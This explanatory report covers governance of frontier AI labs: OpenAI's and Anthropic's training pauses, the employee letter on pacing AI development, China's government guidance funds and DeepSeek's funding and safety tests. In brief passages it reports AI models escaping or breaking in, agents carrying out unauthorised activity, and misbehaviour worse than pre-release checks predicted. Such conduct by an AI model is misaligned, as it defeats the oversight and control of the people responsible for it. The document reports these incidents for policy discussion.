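ChatGPT's developer is formally named OpenAI Group PBC (SiliconANGLE, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, 2026). Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. New shares issued since then will have reduced these percentages. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group regardless of the size of its stake, because it appoints and can remove the company's directors.

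Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff advises on safety, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse that decision, and the Foundation's safety and security committee can stop a release. Employees can also halt a single run. If monitors raise a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

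OpenAI announced the training pause in August without naming the person or committee behind it. Microsoft and the other shareholders had no direct power to stop or restart training, though they could refuse to invest more. Several people whose jobs involved arguing for caution had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

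### Staff, executives and outside evaluators

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of "automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They were therefore asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate pause. They also accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

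Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' letter, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent it on alignment. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about these dangers from the weaker models of the time.

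Under Amodei's plan, laboratories would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents, but he did not propose letting them stop a training run. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026).

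By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. METR, for example, used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, and concluded that AI itself accounted for much of the increase. Without this access, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own estimate.

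On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a firmer limit, under which laboratories would agree not to pass a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. One candidate measure of capability is how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that laboratories use different data, and that training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wanted to combine several measures.

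### Objections to slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed to Meta's own delay. His example implies that each company can hold back a dangerous model without an agreement. This works if the company has good tests and would suffer most of the harm from an accident, but neither condition is assured. Anthropic later admitted, in its assessment of the summer's incidents, that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

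Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's proposed laws because officials with the power to shut down AI could themselves misuse it. He also argued that rules written around the largest laboratories would help those laboratories keep out new competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported both objections and noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay but expected research to continue at the same speed and companies only to withhold the results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

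Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic stays near the front and its good practices spread as rivals compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also pushes rivals to build superintelligence sooner, which is not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

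### Choosing safety, or reacting to harm

On one reading, the pauses show that commercial laboratories will give up speed when safety requires it. The April freeze and the autumn delay are the best evidence for this, because neither followed a public accident. Amodei has also written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

On a less favourable reading, the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and then only briefly and on their own terms. OpenAI's two training pauses fit this reading well, since both followed an escape or break-in by its models and together they lasted about 25 days. Poor tests may explain the timing as much as a lack of will, because a company can't respond to a danger it hasn't detected, but a pause after an irreversible accident is too late in either case.

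All the pauses were voluntary, including those that came before any accident. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the autumn delay, because the company set the original date and decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The article nevertheless accepts that the delay was real, because Anthropic disclosed it in October in its registration statement, where false statements carry legal risk.

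Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, but Amodei wants Congress to require every laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. He is willing to wait four to six times as long if his rivals must do the same, which gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and the race with other laboratories. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

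Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors think about safety. Investors who had read the registration statement already knew about the delay, and funds that track MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares that day.

January will be a better test of the favourable reading. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. If Anthropic missed a standard it had written down in advance and kept waiting while a rival released a stronger model, that would strongly support the favourable reading. Starting on schedule without meeting the standard would count heavily against it. Evaluators inside the company could record the standard and the planned dates, and check whether chips freed by the delay went to safety work or to other research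 on more capable models.

The reason for a pause also matters. A company that cared only about sales might still shelve a model that doesn't follow its instructions. Holding back a popular model because it could help someone make a biological weapon would be stronger evidence that a company puts safety ahead of sales.

OpenAI could also supply evidence from incidents that did not lead to a pause. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. A dated list of these cases, including what the company stopped after each one and for how long, would show how serious an incident has to be before the company slows down at all.

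## China's government guidance funds

American AI labs raise most of their money from technology companies and private investors, while young Chinese AI companies are more likely to raise it from the state, often by selling shares to a government guidance fund. Besides seeking a return, these funds may support a strategic technology or bring jobs to a poor province. The central government and some local governments set up the first ones in the early 2000s.

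### From a public budget to an AI company

A guidance fund gets its money from taxes, land sales, and state-owned companies and banks that invest alongside the government. Most of the money passes through at least one other fund. For example, the finance ministry might put one yuan into a national fund, which passes it on to a regional fund for the Yangtze River Delta. The regional fund invests it in a privately managed fund that also holds money from a city government and a state bank. That fund's managers then use the yuan to buy shares in a robotics start-up, which gives the ministry a tiny indirect stake in a company it did not choose.

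Officials still have a lot of influence over what a fund invests in, because they decide which industries and places it should support. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) says that a government agency typically acts as the fund's general partner and can veto investments. In other funds the government is a limited partner, which would normally leave investment decisions to the fund's managers. But *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) explains that government limited partners often add restrictions after paying in their money, to favour particular companies or places.

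Many funds also have to invest locally. Chambers' *Alternative Funds 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes the usual arrangement, in which a guidance fund requires any private fund it backs to invest in a designated area. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a private fund on condition that the fund invests 300 million yuan in local companies. If the good local AI companies need only 100 million yuan, the managers have to back weaker ones or persuade companies from elsewhere to move. Jin Yuhang runs an investment firm in Sichuan that used to raise money mainly from private investors. He complained in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)* (2025) that he seemed to have become the "Minister of Investment Promotion".

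The central government has tried to loosen these rules. On 16 December 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed how to make the funds more professional and stop them displacing private capital, according to Caixin's *Balancing Safety, Returns and Local Economic Benefits* (2025). New guidance in early 2025 encouraged more investment across regional borders and more tolerance of losses.

### Why long-term money can be impatient

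Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that their real horizons are usually much shorter. One likely reason is that an investment does little for a local leader's promotion if it pays off after the leader has moved on.

Losses can also get officials into trouble, because the state closely supervises its assets. Suppose an official can invest 10 million yuan in either a start-up or an established supplier. The start-up investment has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 300 million and is otherwise worth nothing, while the supplier's shares will almost certainly be worth 13 million. The start-up investment is worth 30 million on average, more than twice as much. But nine times out of ten, the official who chose it has to explain to auditors where 10 million yuan of public money went. Officials who are punished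 for every loss can hardly make this kind of investment.

Buyback clauses add to the pressure for quick returns. They let an investor make the company or its founder repurchase the investor's shares, at a return agreed in advance, if the company misses a target. The target is usually a stock-market listing by a certain date, according to Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan and can demand it back with 8% interest, compounded annually, if the company has not listed within five years. A company that misses the deadline would owe about 147 million yuan, probably when it is already struggling to raise money.

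About 90% of Chinese private-equity projects include redemption clauses, which let investors demand that their shares be bought back, while Silicon Valley investors have used them sparingly, according to Caixin's *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (2024). Some agreements make founders personally liable for the buyback, and in one dispute the liability passed to a founder's widow. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) notes that China has no comprehensive personal bankruptcy law that would let a founder clear the debt.

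Investors rarely recover the full amount the clauses promise. A Shanghai law firm found that courts favoured investors in more than 82% of buyback disputes but that only 4.62% ended with full repayment, according to Caixin's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). In Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights*, a director of a state-owned investment group says that state funds often include the clauses just to avoid blame, because they face so many audits and inspections.

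A buyback clause is the opposite of a soft budget constraint for the founder. It discourages slow or uncertain research and anything else that might delay a listing, which could include a long round of safety tests.

### Following $912 billion to its destination

Beraja and colleagues traced which companies ultimately received the state's money. They combined two commercial investment databases with the registration records of 80 million Chinese firms, which list each firm's shareholders. They started with 1,863 government funds and looked up what each one owned. If a fund owned part of another fund, they looked up what that fund owned, and continued for up to four layers until they reached a company that sells goods or services. This led them through 6,514 intermediate funds to 45,419 companies and linked more than 90% of the money to a company. Looking only at direct investments would have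 missed 73% of it.

The government funds had invested $912 billion by the middle of 2023, about 23% of it in AI. The AI investments came to $184 billion in 9,623 companies. That is only about 20% of the total, perhaps because the 23% refers to the money the researchers could trace. Private funds put a similar share, 21%, into AI.

The total counts Chinese government funds' investment in any company whose registered business description includes a term such as "machine learning", "big data" or "automation", so it covers many firms that do not build frontier models. It is only about 1.3 times what investors have put into Anthropic, and it is spread over nearly ten thousand firms, an average of about $19 million each.

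Government funds were also more evenly spread across China than private funds, which clustered in the richer coastal provinces and left many poorer provinces with hardly any. Beraja and colleagues think government funds partly fill this gap, since China's restrictions on internal migration stop some founders from moving to where the private investors are.

The researchers then compared how much software the companies produced. The table shows how far companies with each kind of investor were ahead of AI companies without venture funding. The figures for 2023 and for growth are adjusted for each company's age and its initial amount of software.

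| Lead over AI companies without venture funding | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Software products by the end of 2023 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Growth in software output, in percentage points | 507 | 380 |

Companies with government investors started with less software than companies with private investors and grew faster, but still ended up with far less. Beraja and colleagues argue that this growth is hard to reconcile with theories in which corruption or bias wastes the state's money. The growth suggests that the money did not simply disappear into shell companies, but it does not show that officials chose well or that their investment caused the growth.

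Part of the difference in growth rates comes from different starting points. A company that goes from one product to six has grown by 500%, while one that goes from three to 14 has grown by only 367%, despite adding more than twice as many products. A modest product also counts the same as a very successful one.

Selection is a more serious problem. A city might invest in a facial-recognition company because the city's police are about to order a system from the company. The company would then write a lot of software after the investment, even if only the order caused it. The two groups also overlap, since 4,115 of the 9,623 companies had both government and private investors. Comparing companies that narrowly won a government investment with companies that narrowly missed one would come closer to isolating the effect of the investment.

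Companies with a government investor from their own area had about as much software beforehand as companies whose government investor came from elsewhere, but by 2023 they had produced about two more software products on average. Beraja and colleagues infer that local funds can spot promising companies in ways that the data do not capture, but local funds may also be better able to help a company after investing. Private funds had an even larger advantage in their own areas, which suggests that knowing the local companies matters, since private funds have fewer favours to offer.

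### Private investors follow the state

Among the companies with both government and private investors, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Beraja and colleagues compared how likely private investors were to follow different kinds of government investment, using indirect investment by a fund from another area as the baseline. Private investment was 21 percentage points more likely to follow when a fund from the company's own area bought shares directly, 17 points more likely when a fund from elsewhere did so, and only 7 points more likely when a local fund invested indirectly. Overall, 53% of companies that already had government money went on to attract private money.

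Direct investments mattered most for companies with little software to show. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors learn something from the government's choice of a particular company, beyond the fact that it has government money. What they learn may have little to do with technology, since a government shareholder can be a sign that a company will get its permits, win public contracts or fit the next policy. Private investors would have good reason to value that even if a competitor had a better product.

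### What fund managers think of government partners

Colonnelli and colleagues tested whether fund managers want the state's money. This is hard to tell from real deals, because government investors also tend to be larger and to prefer particular industries. In late 2019 the researchers worked with Zero2IPO, a Chinese firm that collects data on investment funds and introduces managers to investors. They wrote profiles of imaginary limited partners and randomly varied details including size, location and government ties.

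The 688 managers each rated 20 profiles from 1 to 10. To encourage honest answers, Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors. They were also told to assume that the partner already wanted to work with them, so that a low rating would not simply mean they expected a refusal.

Government ties lowered the rating by 0.114 points from an average of about 6.4, a small effect equal to about 6% of a standard deviation (the usual spread of the ratings). Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid a government partner. This is a rough estimate, based on comparing the effect of government ties with the effect of the partner's size.

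The effect of government ties on ratings varied widely with the level of government and the manager's ownership. Ties to the central government lowered the rating by 0.327 points and ties to a province lowered it by 0.112. Ties to a local government raised it by 0.105, although that could be chance. Private managers rated government partners 0.173 points lower, and the best-performing private managers disliked them most, while managers with some state ownership did not mind them.

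A parallel experiment with 312 limited partners gave the opposite result. They gave fund managers an average rating of 4.3. Already having government investors raised a manager's rating by 0.652 points, more than any other characteristic did.

Colonnelli and colleagues explain both results by who benefits from a government partner. The partner can speed up permits and provide connections, which makes the fund more valuable to all its investors. But the manager has to put up with interference, and the government may also bargain for a large share of the gains. In a 2021 follow-up survey, the 361 managers most often chose interference in investment decisions as the main drawback and better support from local government as the main advantage.

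These results suggest another explanation for why state-owned fund managers had a median annual return of about 23%, compared with 31% for private ones: if the best private managers avoid government money, officials have to choose from a weaker group. Critics often blame officials for choosing badly. The return figures are incomplete and come from managers' own reports. The experiment covered venture capital and private equity generally, not just AI, and the managers who took part worked for larger and more successful firms than average. It also took place in 2019, when managers could turn down state money more easily than they can now.

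### The 2014 budget law

*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) uses a change in the law to estimate what happens when a city switches from subsidies to investment funds. Local governments had long attracted companies with subsidies, sometimes paying for them by borrowing outside their official budgets. An amended Budget Law, in force from January 2015, required them to put all their spending in the budget and restricted their borrowing. A separate notice stopped them from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed growth to win promotion, so many turned to funds. Wuhan's government, for instance, announced in 2015 that money for industry should buy shares instead of paying for subsidies.

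The law affected some cities more than others, since a city that had paid large subsidies had more to replace. Cheng and colleagues measured each city's subsidies relative to its economy in 2011–2013, and followed the cities from 2009 to 2021. They found that, after the reform, 1% more in earlier subsidies led to 0.38% more government venture investments, 0.35% more private investments and 0.08% fewer new firms.

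Suppose one of two otherwise similar cities had subsidised firms twice as heavily as the other. After the reform, its number of government deals would rise by about 30% relative to the other city's, and its private deals by about 28%, while new firms would fall by about 5%. Cheng and colleagues also found that new firms had slightly more capital and that other inventors cited the city's patents more often. They conclude that funds are more selective than subsidies and discourage weaker firms from starting. The evidence for an increase in patents granted was weaker, because the increase disappeared when they allowed for different trends in each province.

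The estimates cover the whole switch from subsidies to funds, so they cannot isolate the effect of the funds. The loss of subsidies, rather than the funds, may have caused the decline in new companies. Some of the growth in private investment came from deals that private and government funds made together. But private deals without a government partner also increased, which supports the view that government funds attract more private money than they drive away. The study covers every industry, and an AI company that needs thousands of chips may respond differently from a small manufacturer.

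Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds invest in older and larger companies than private funds do. This could be consistent with the evidence that the state usually invests in AI companies first, because the two findings cover different deals. Cheng and colleagues counted every deal in every industry, including later rounds, whereas the 71% figure describes the first investments in AI companies that eventually had both kinds of investor. The state could be investing early in AI while favoring more established companies in other industries.

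### The state's share by 2026

The state's share of venture funding has grown, though estimates of its size differ widely. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, a partner at Lighthouse Capital says that state-backed limited partners' contribution to yuan funds rose from 20% in 2014 to 41% in 2023. Wang puts the state's share of new limited-partner money at 82% in 2024. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data showing that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of committed private-equity capital in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021.

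The sources probably disagree largely because they count different things. In Colonnelli and colleagues' data for 2015–2019, about half of limited partners had some state ownership, but these partners invested six times as much on average as the others, so they supplied more than 80% of the money. The state's share also depends on whether an investor with a small government shareholder counts as part of the state.

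The state's share also rose because other investors left. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture investment in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, according to Wang. American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and chip companies drove some of them away. New Chinese rules in 2018 cut off a large source of private money, and the government's campaign against big technology companies in 2021 made it harder for investors to sell their shares. Because the market shrank, a 90% share may represent less money than a smaller share of a larger market. Fundraising recovered in 2025, according to the law firm Guantao, but government funds remained the most important source.

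The central government has also set up new funds. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its export controls on chips, two ministries created a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It targets young companies working on anything from chips and data to robots and self-driving cars. Later that year the government launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Its three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, have signed more than 25 deals in AI, quantum technology, medicines and other priority industries.

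An older national fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund or "Big Fund", concentrates on chips. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It has backed the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and companies that supply them with equipment. The 2024 round alone was more than twice the size of the two 2025 national funds for AI start-ups combined.

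The new funds are small by American standards. The 60 billion yuan AI fund is smaller than the single round Anthropic raised in September 2025. A Chinese laboratory training a frontier model would need most of such a fund, or money from elsewhere. But the state also supports AI in other ways, such as by planning data centres.

### Waste, or the price of an industry

Some Chinese investors think state money has inflated a bubble. Wang reports their concerns that AI companies' valuations have risen faster than their revenue and that investors hope to sell their shares before the market falls. They also point to roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that have closed or deregistered in two years. Wang accepts that the market may correct itself but thinks these are more likely to be signs of industrial policy. China financed solar panels and electric cars in a similar way and became a leading producer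 of both.

The number of closures shows very little. Beraja and colleagues' keyword search found about 1.4 million AI companies. If the count of 80,000 closures used a similar definition, less than 3% of companies closed each year, which would not be unusual for young firms. Many of the closed companies may have had little to do with AI beyond a word in their registration papers.

Failed companies teach investors more when they were trying different things. Investors can learn from ten start-ups with different designs for a cheaper AI chip even if nine of them fail, but ten cities that each fund a nearly identical chatbot learn much less. Local investment rules encourage this duplication, because every city wants its own company in whatever industry Beijing has named as a priority.

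A successful industry does not prove that the funds were worth the money either, because private investors might have built it for less. This is less likely for AI in China, where private capital is scarce, than it would be in California. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether the results justify the cost. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the model "no silver bullet" but sees many advantages over older kinds of industrial policy.

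Duplication also affects safety. Ten laboratories building similar models need ten teams to test them, and experienced testers are scarce. A regulator has to inspect ten developers instead of one. But the state has less reason to protect any single company, so officials may find it easier to stop a careless one.

### Do the funds ask for safety?

Beraja and colleagues list location, industry and a company's stage of growth as the subjects that government funds' rules typically cover, and do not include safety. None of the three studies reports a fund that made its money conditional on safety tests or on a plan for handling dangerous models, but none set out to look for such a condition, and an individual fund's contracts could contain one. Chinese AI companies also have to follow national safety rules whoever owns their shares.

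Officials could attach conditions to guidance funds' investments. For example, a fund could pay in instalments and withhold the next one until an outside laboratory had tested the company's model. About four-fifths of government funds' AI investments go through other funds, and for those investments each fund would have to write the condition into its contract with the next. Local officials might resist, because withholding money would delay the growth they invested to get.

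Changing the buyback clauses would be simpler. If a company delayed a model for safety tests, the clause could extend its deadline for listing by the same number of months. The founder in the earlier example would then no longer risk a bill of 147 million yuan because of the tests. Someone independent would have to confirm that the delay was for safety testing.

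## DeepSeek: from a hedge fund's money to state investors

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou that became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, initially paid for the laboratory through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, rather than with money from a guidance fund. DeepSeek accepted outside investors, including a state fund, only in June 2026.

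### Three years on High-Flyer's money

A hedge fund trades with its clients' money and keeps fees and a share of any profit. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, meaning computer models choose its trades, so it already employed programmers and owned powerful chips. In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a type that American export controls have kept out of China since 2022.

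CIW's analyst newsletter *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* sums up Liang's old policy as "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". He had no limited partners who wanted their money back within ten years and no city officials asking him to open an office in their city, so he could aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities, without first finding a product to sell. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors at an online meeting in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever made its models more intelligent and nothing else.

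DeepSeek also gives its models away. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, was the largest open-weight model to date; anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. For text generated by its own V4 service, DeepSeek charged about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. A laboratory that depended on sales would struggle to give its models away and keep its prices that low. But the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Zhipu also release open-weight models while answering to outside investors, so a laboratory doesn't need a rich patron to release its models openly.

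This freedom has mixed effects on safety. Liang was under no pressure to launch a model before a funding deadline, but no outside shareholder could have stopped him from launching a dangerous one.

Competitors' salaries helped end the arrangement. CIW reports that three researchers left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and argues that DeepSeek raised money only to keep its staff. Technology companies often pay researchers partly in options to buy shares at a fixed price, which are hard to value if nobody has ever bought the company's shares. Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026) adds a second motive, the cost of compute. The amount first discussed, about $300 million, fits CIW's explanation. DeepSeek later raised more than 70 times as much, which makes sense only if it also needed a lot of compute.

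### Two funding rounds in 2026

DeepSeek never announced the first round and has not confirmed the size of the second. The table separates official records from figures that journalists obtained from unnamed people.

| When (2026) | Official records | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Liang's direct stake rises from 1% to 34% | Talks at valuations of $10 billion, then $20 billion |
| May | – | The chip "Big Fund" is negotiating to lead a round at $45 billion |
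| June–July | A partnership and the National AI Industry Investment Fund become shareholders | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) raised, including 20 billion from Liang |
| October–November | A second partnership, with 31 new investors, takes 17.265% | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) raised, at a valuation of 615.5 billion |

The largest outside investor in the first round was Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, with 10 billion yuan, followed by the battery maker CATL with 5 billion. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (Liu, 2026) reports that each of them invested about 10 billion yuan in the second round, and that DeepSeek had originally sought only 50 billion.

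Filings by other companies support the reported first-round valuation. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, told its stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. At that price, DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan, or about $52 billion. Jiuan Medical reported paying 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies a valuation of 357 billion yuan. Reuters cautions that the filings do not specify what kind of shares or rights the investors bought.

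Registered capital, a nominal sum that determines each shareholder's percentage, provides another check on the reported figures. DeepSeek's rose from 15 million yuan in April to 16.45 million in July, so the new shares made up 8.8% of the company. At Korrun's price they were worth 31 billion yuan, which equals the reported 51 billion minus Liang's 20 billion, so Liang probably bought his own shares separately, perhaps in April. The second round's figures are also consistent, because 105.5 billion yuan for 17.265% implies a value of 611 billion, less than 1% below the reported figure.

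### Did the Big Fund invest?

The Big Fund negotiated to invest in DeepSeek but did not become a direct shareholder. In May, The Decoder's *Deepseek nears $45 billion valuation as China's state chip fund leads round* relayed a Financial Times report that the fund was leading the talks. When the business registry listed the investors in July, the only state fund among the direct shareholders was the separate National AI Industry Investment Fund, with a stake of about 0.28%, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

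Even so, some of the Big Fund's money probably reached DeepSeek through the AI fund. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the AI fund's initial 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the Big Fund. The AI fund considered leading the round before it settled on investing about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

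### Liang keeps the votes

Most outside investors hold their stakes in DeepSeek as limited partners in two partnerships. The general partner of both is a company of which Liang owns 99%. The limited partners share in any gains but have no votes. Investors in the first round also agreed not to sell for five years. The exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares directly, has voting rights and may sell at any time.

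Liang owned 89.5% of DeepSeek in May. The shares issued since then would dilute his stake to 67.4%, which matches the 67.42% estimate in IT Home's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*. Because he also controls the partnerships' votes, he has more than 99% of the votes in total.

CIW concludes from the state fund's special position that companies dealing with DeepSeek are really dealing with Liang and Beijing. But the fund's 0.28% vote cannot decide anything unless its contract also gives it a veto. Officials may not need a veto, because they have stronger ways to influence a Chinese company than shareholder votes.

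The second round brought in more state money without giving the state more votes. China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, joined the second partnership, and state capital supplied 27% of the round, by Liu's account. That amounts to about 4.7% of DeepSeek. With the AI fund's shares, the state's known interest is roughly 5%, not counting any public money in the private funds that took part.

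According to Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, some state investors stayed out because their own rules barred them from investing through such a structure. Others asked for better terms and found that the terms were not negotiable. Few Chinese start-ups could treat investors like this. Many founders have to accept buyback clauses, while DeepSeek's first investors promised to wait.

Even so, commercial pressure is growing. Mint reports that some investors want DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users, and that the company is expanding its teams for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. DeepSeek appointed a chief financial officer in September and hired CITIC Securities, whose investment arm joined the second round, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Liang can outvote any shareholder who objects to a slow or unprofitable project, but he may find it harder to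 ignore his own researchers, whose options would lose value if the share price fell.

### What the state controls without shares

In April 2026, Chinese regulators told several technology firms to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. The article named Moonshot AI and StepFun but not DeepSeek. The US government also restricts American investment in Chinese AI. A Chinese laboratory that needs tens of billions of yuan therefore has to raise most of it in China, where the state and state-owned companies have much of the money.

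Chips are a second source of influence. Export controls leave Chinese laboratories partly dependent on domestic AI chips, which are at least two generations behind, according to Minfin's *DeepSeek наближається до оцінки у $45 млрд* (2026). DeepSeek tuned V4 to run on the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip. This helps with inference, which means answering users' requests. Training is harder to move to new hardware because thousands of chips must work together for weeks, and a fault in a few can interrupt the run.

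Chen Wei-ting reports in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%* that DeepSeek gave early access to V4 to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. DeepSeek also announced that prices would fall further once more of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips became available in the second half of the year. Its prices therefore depend partly on how many chips Huawei can supply.

Problems with Huawei's chips have reportedly delayed at least one DeepSeek model. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia for training. R1's expected successor, R2, missed a planned launch in May. One source also blamed slow data labelling, so the chips may not explain the whole delay. Neither reported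 cause was related to safety.

The state can also affect whether DeepSeek may give its models away abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models and agents. Days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek had completed registration to release open models and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The controls would not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app, because the model stays on the company's computers.

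A registration step could improve safety, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and an official who could refuse registration would have a chance to stop a dangerous release. That depends on what officials check, and the explanation given with the announcement was about keeping control of Chinese technology.

### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in September 2025, alongside a peer-reviewed paper in Nature. It tested the model on public sets of harmful and biased questions, on questions in dozens of languages, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating improved when DeepSeek added a separate filter that screens conversations.

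Someone who downloads R1 can leave out the filter. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that further training by others could also remove the protections built into a public model. For an open-weight developer, tests of refusals are therefore less informative than tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure how much a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, for example, if it never refused. The R1 tests mainly covered refusals and harmful answers.

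DeepSeek published these tests about nine months before it had a state shareholder, so the state's investment cannot explain them. The reported terms of the 2026 rounds cover votes, resale and investors' identities, but not safety. A researcher could check whether state ownership changed anything by comparing the R1 tests with what DeepSeek publishes about models released after June 2026, starting with V4.1-Flash in September. Even if the later testing were more thorough, it would be hard to credit the new shareholders, since national rules and more capable models could also have prompted it.

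Zhang raises a different concern, that a government with a stake in a company may hesitate to act against it, including on safety. She is writing mainly about proposals for the US government to buy stakes in American laboratories. The Chinese state's 5% of DeepSeek is worth about 30 billion yuan at the latest valuation, which is small for a government. China Mobile and the other state-owned investors might care more about their own parts of that stake.

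### Is DeepSeek a success for state planning?

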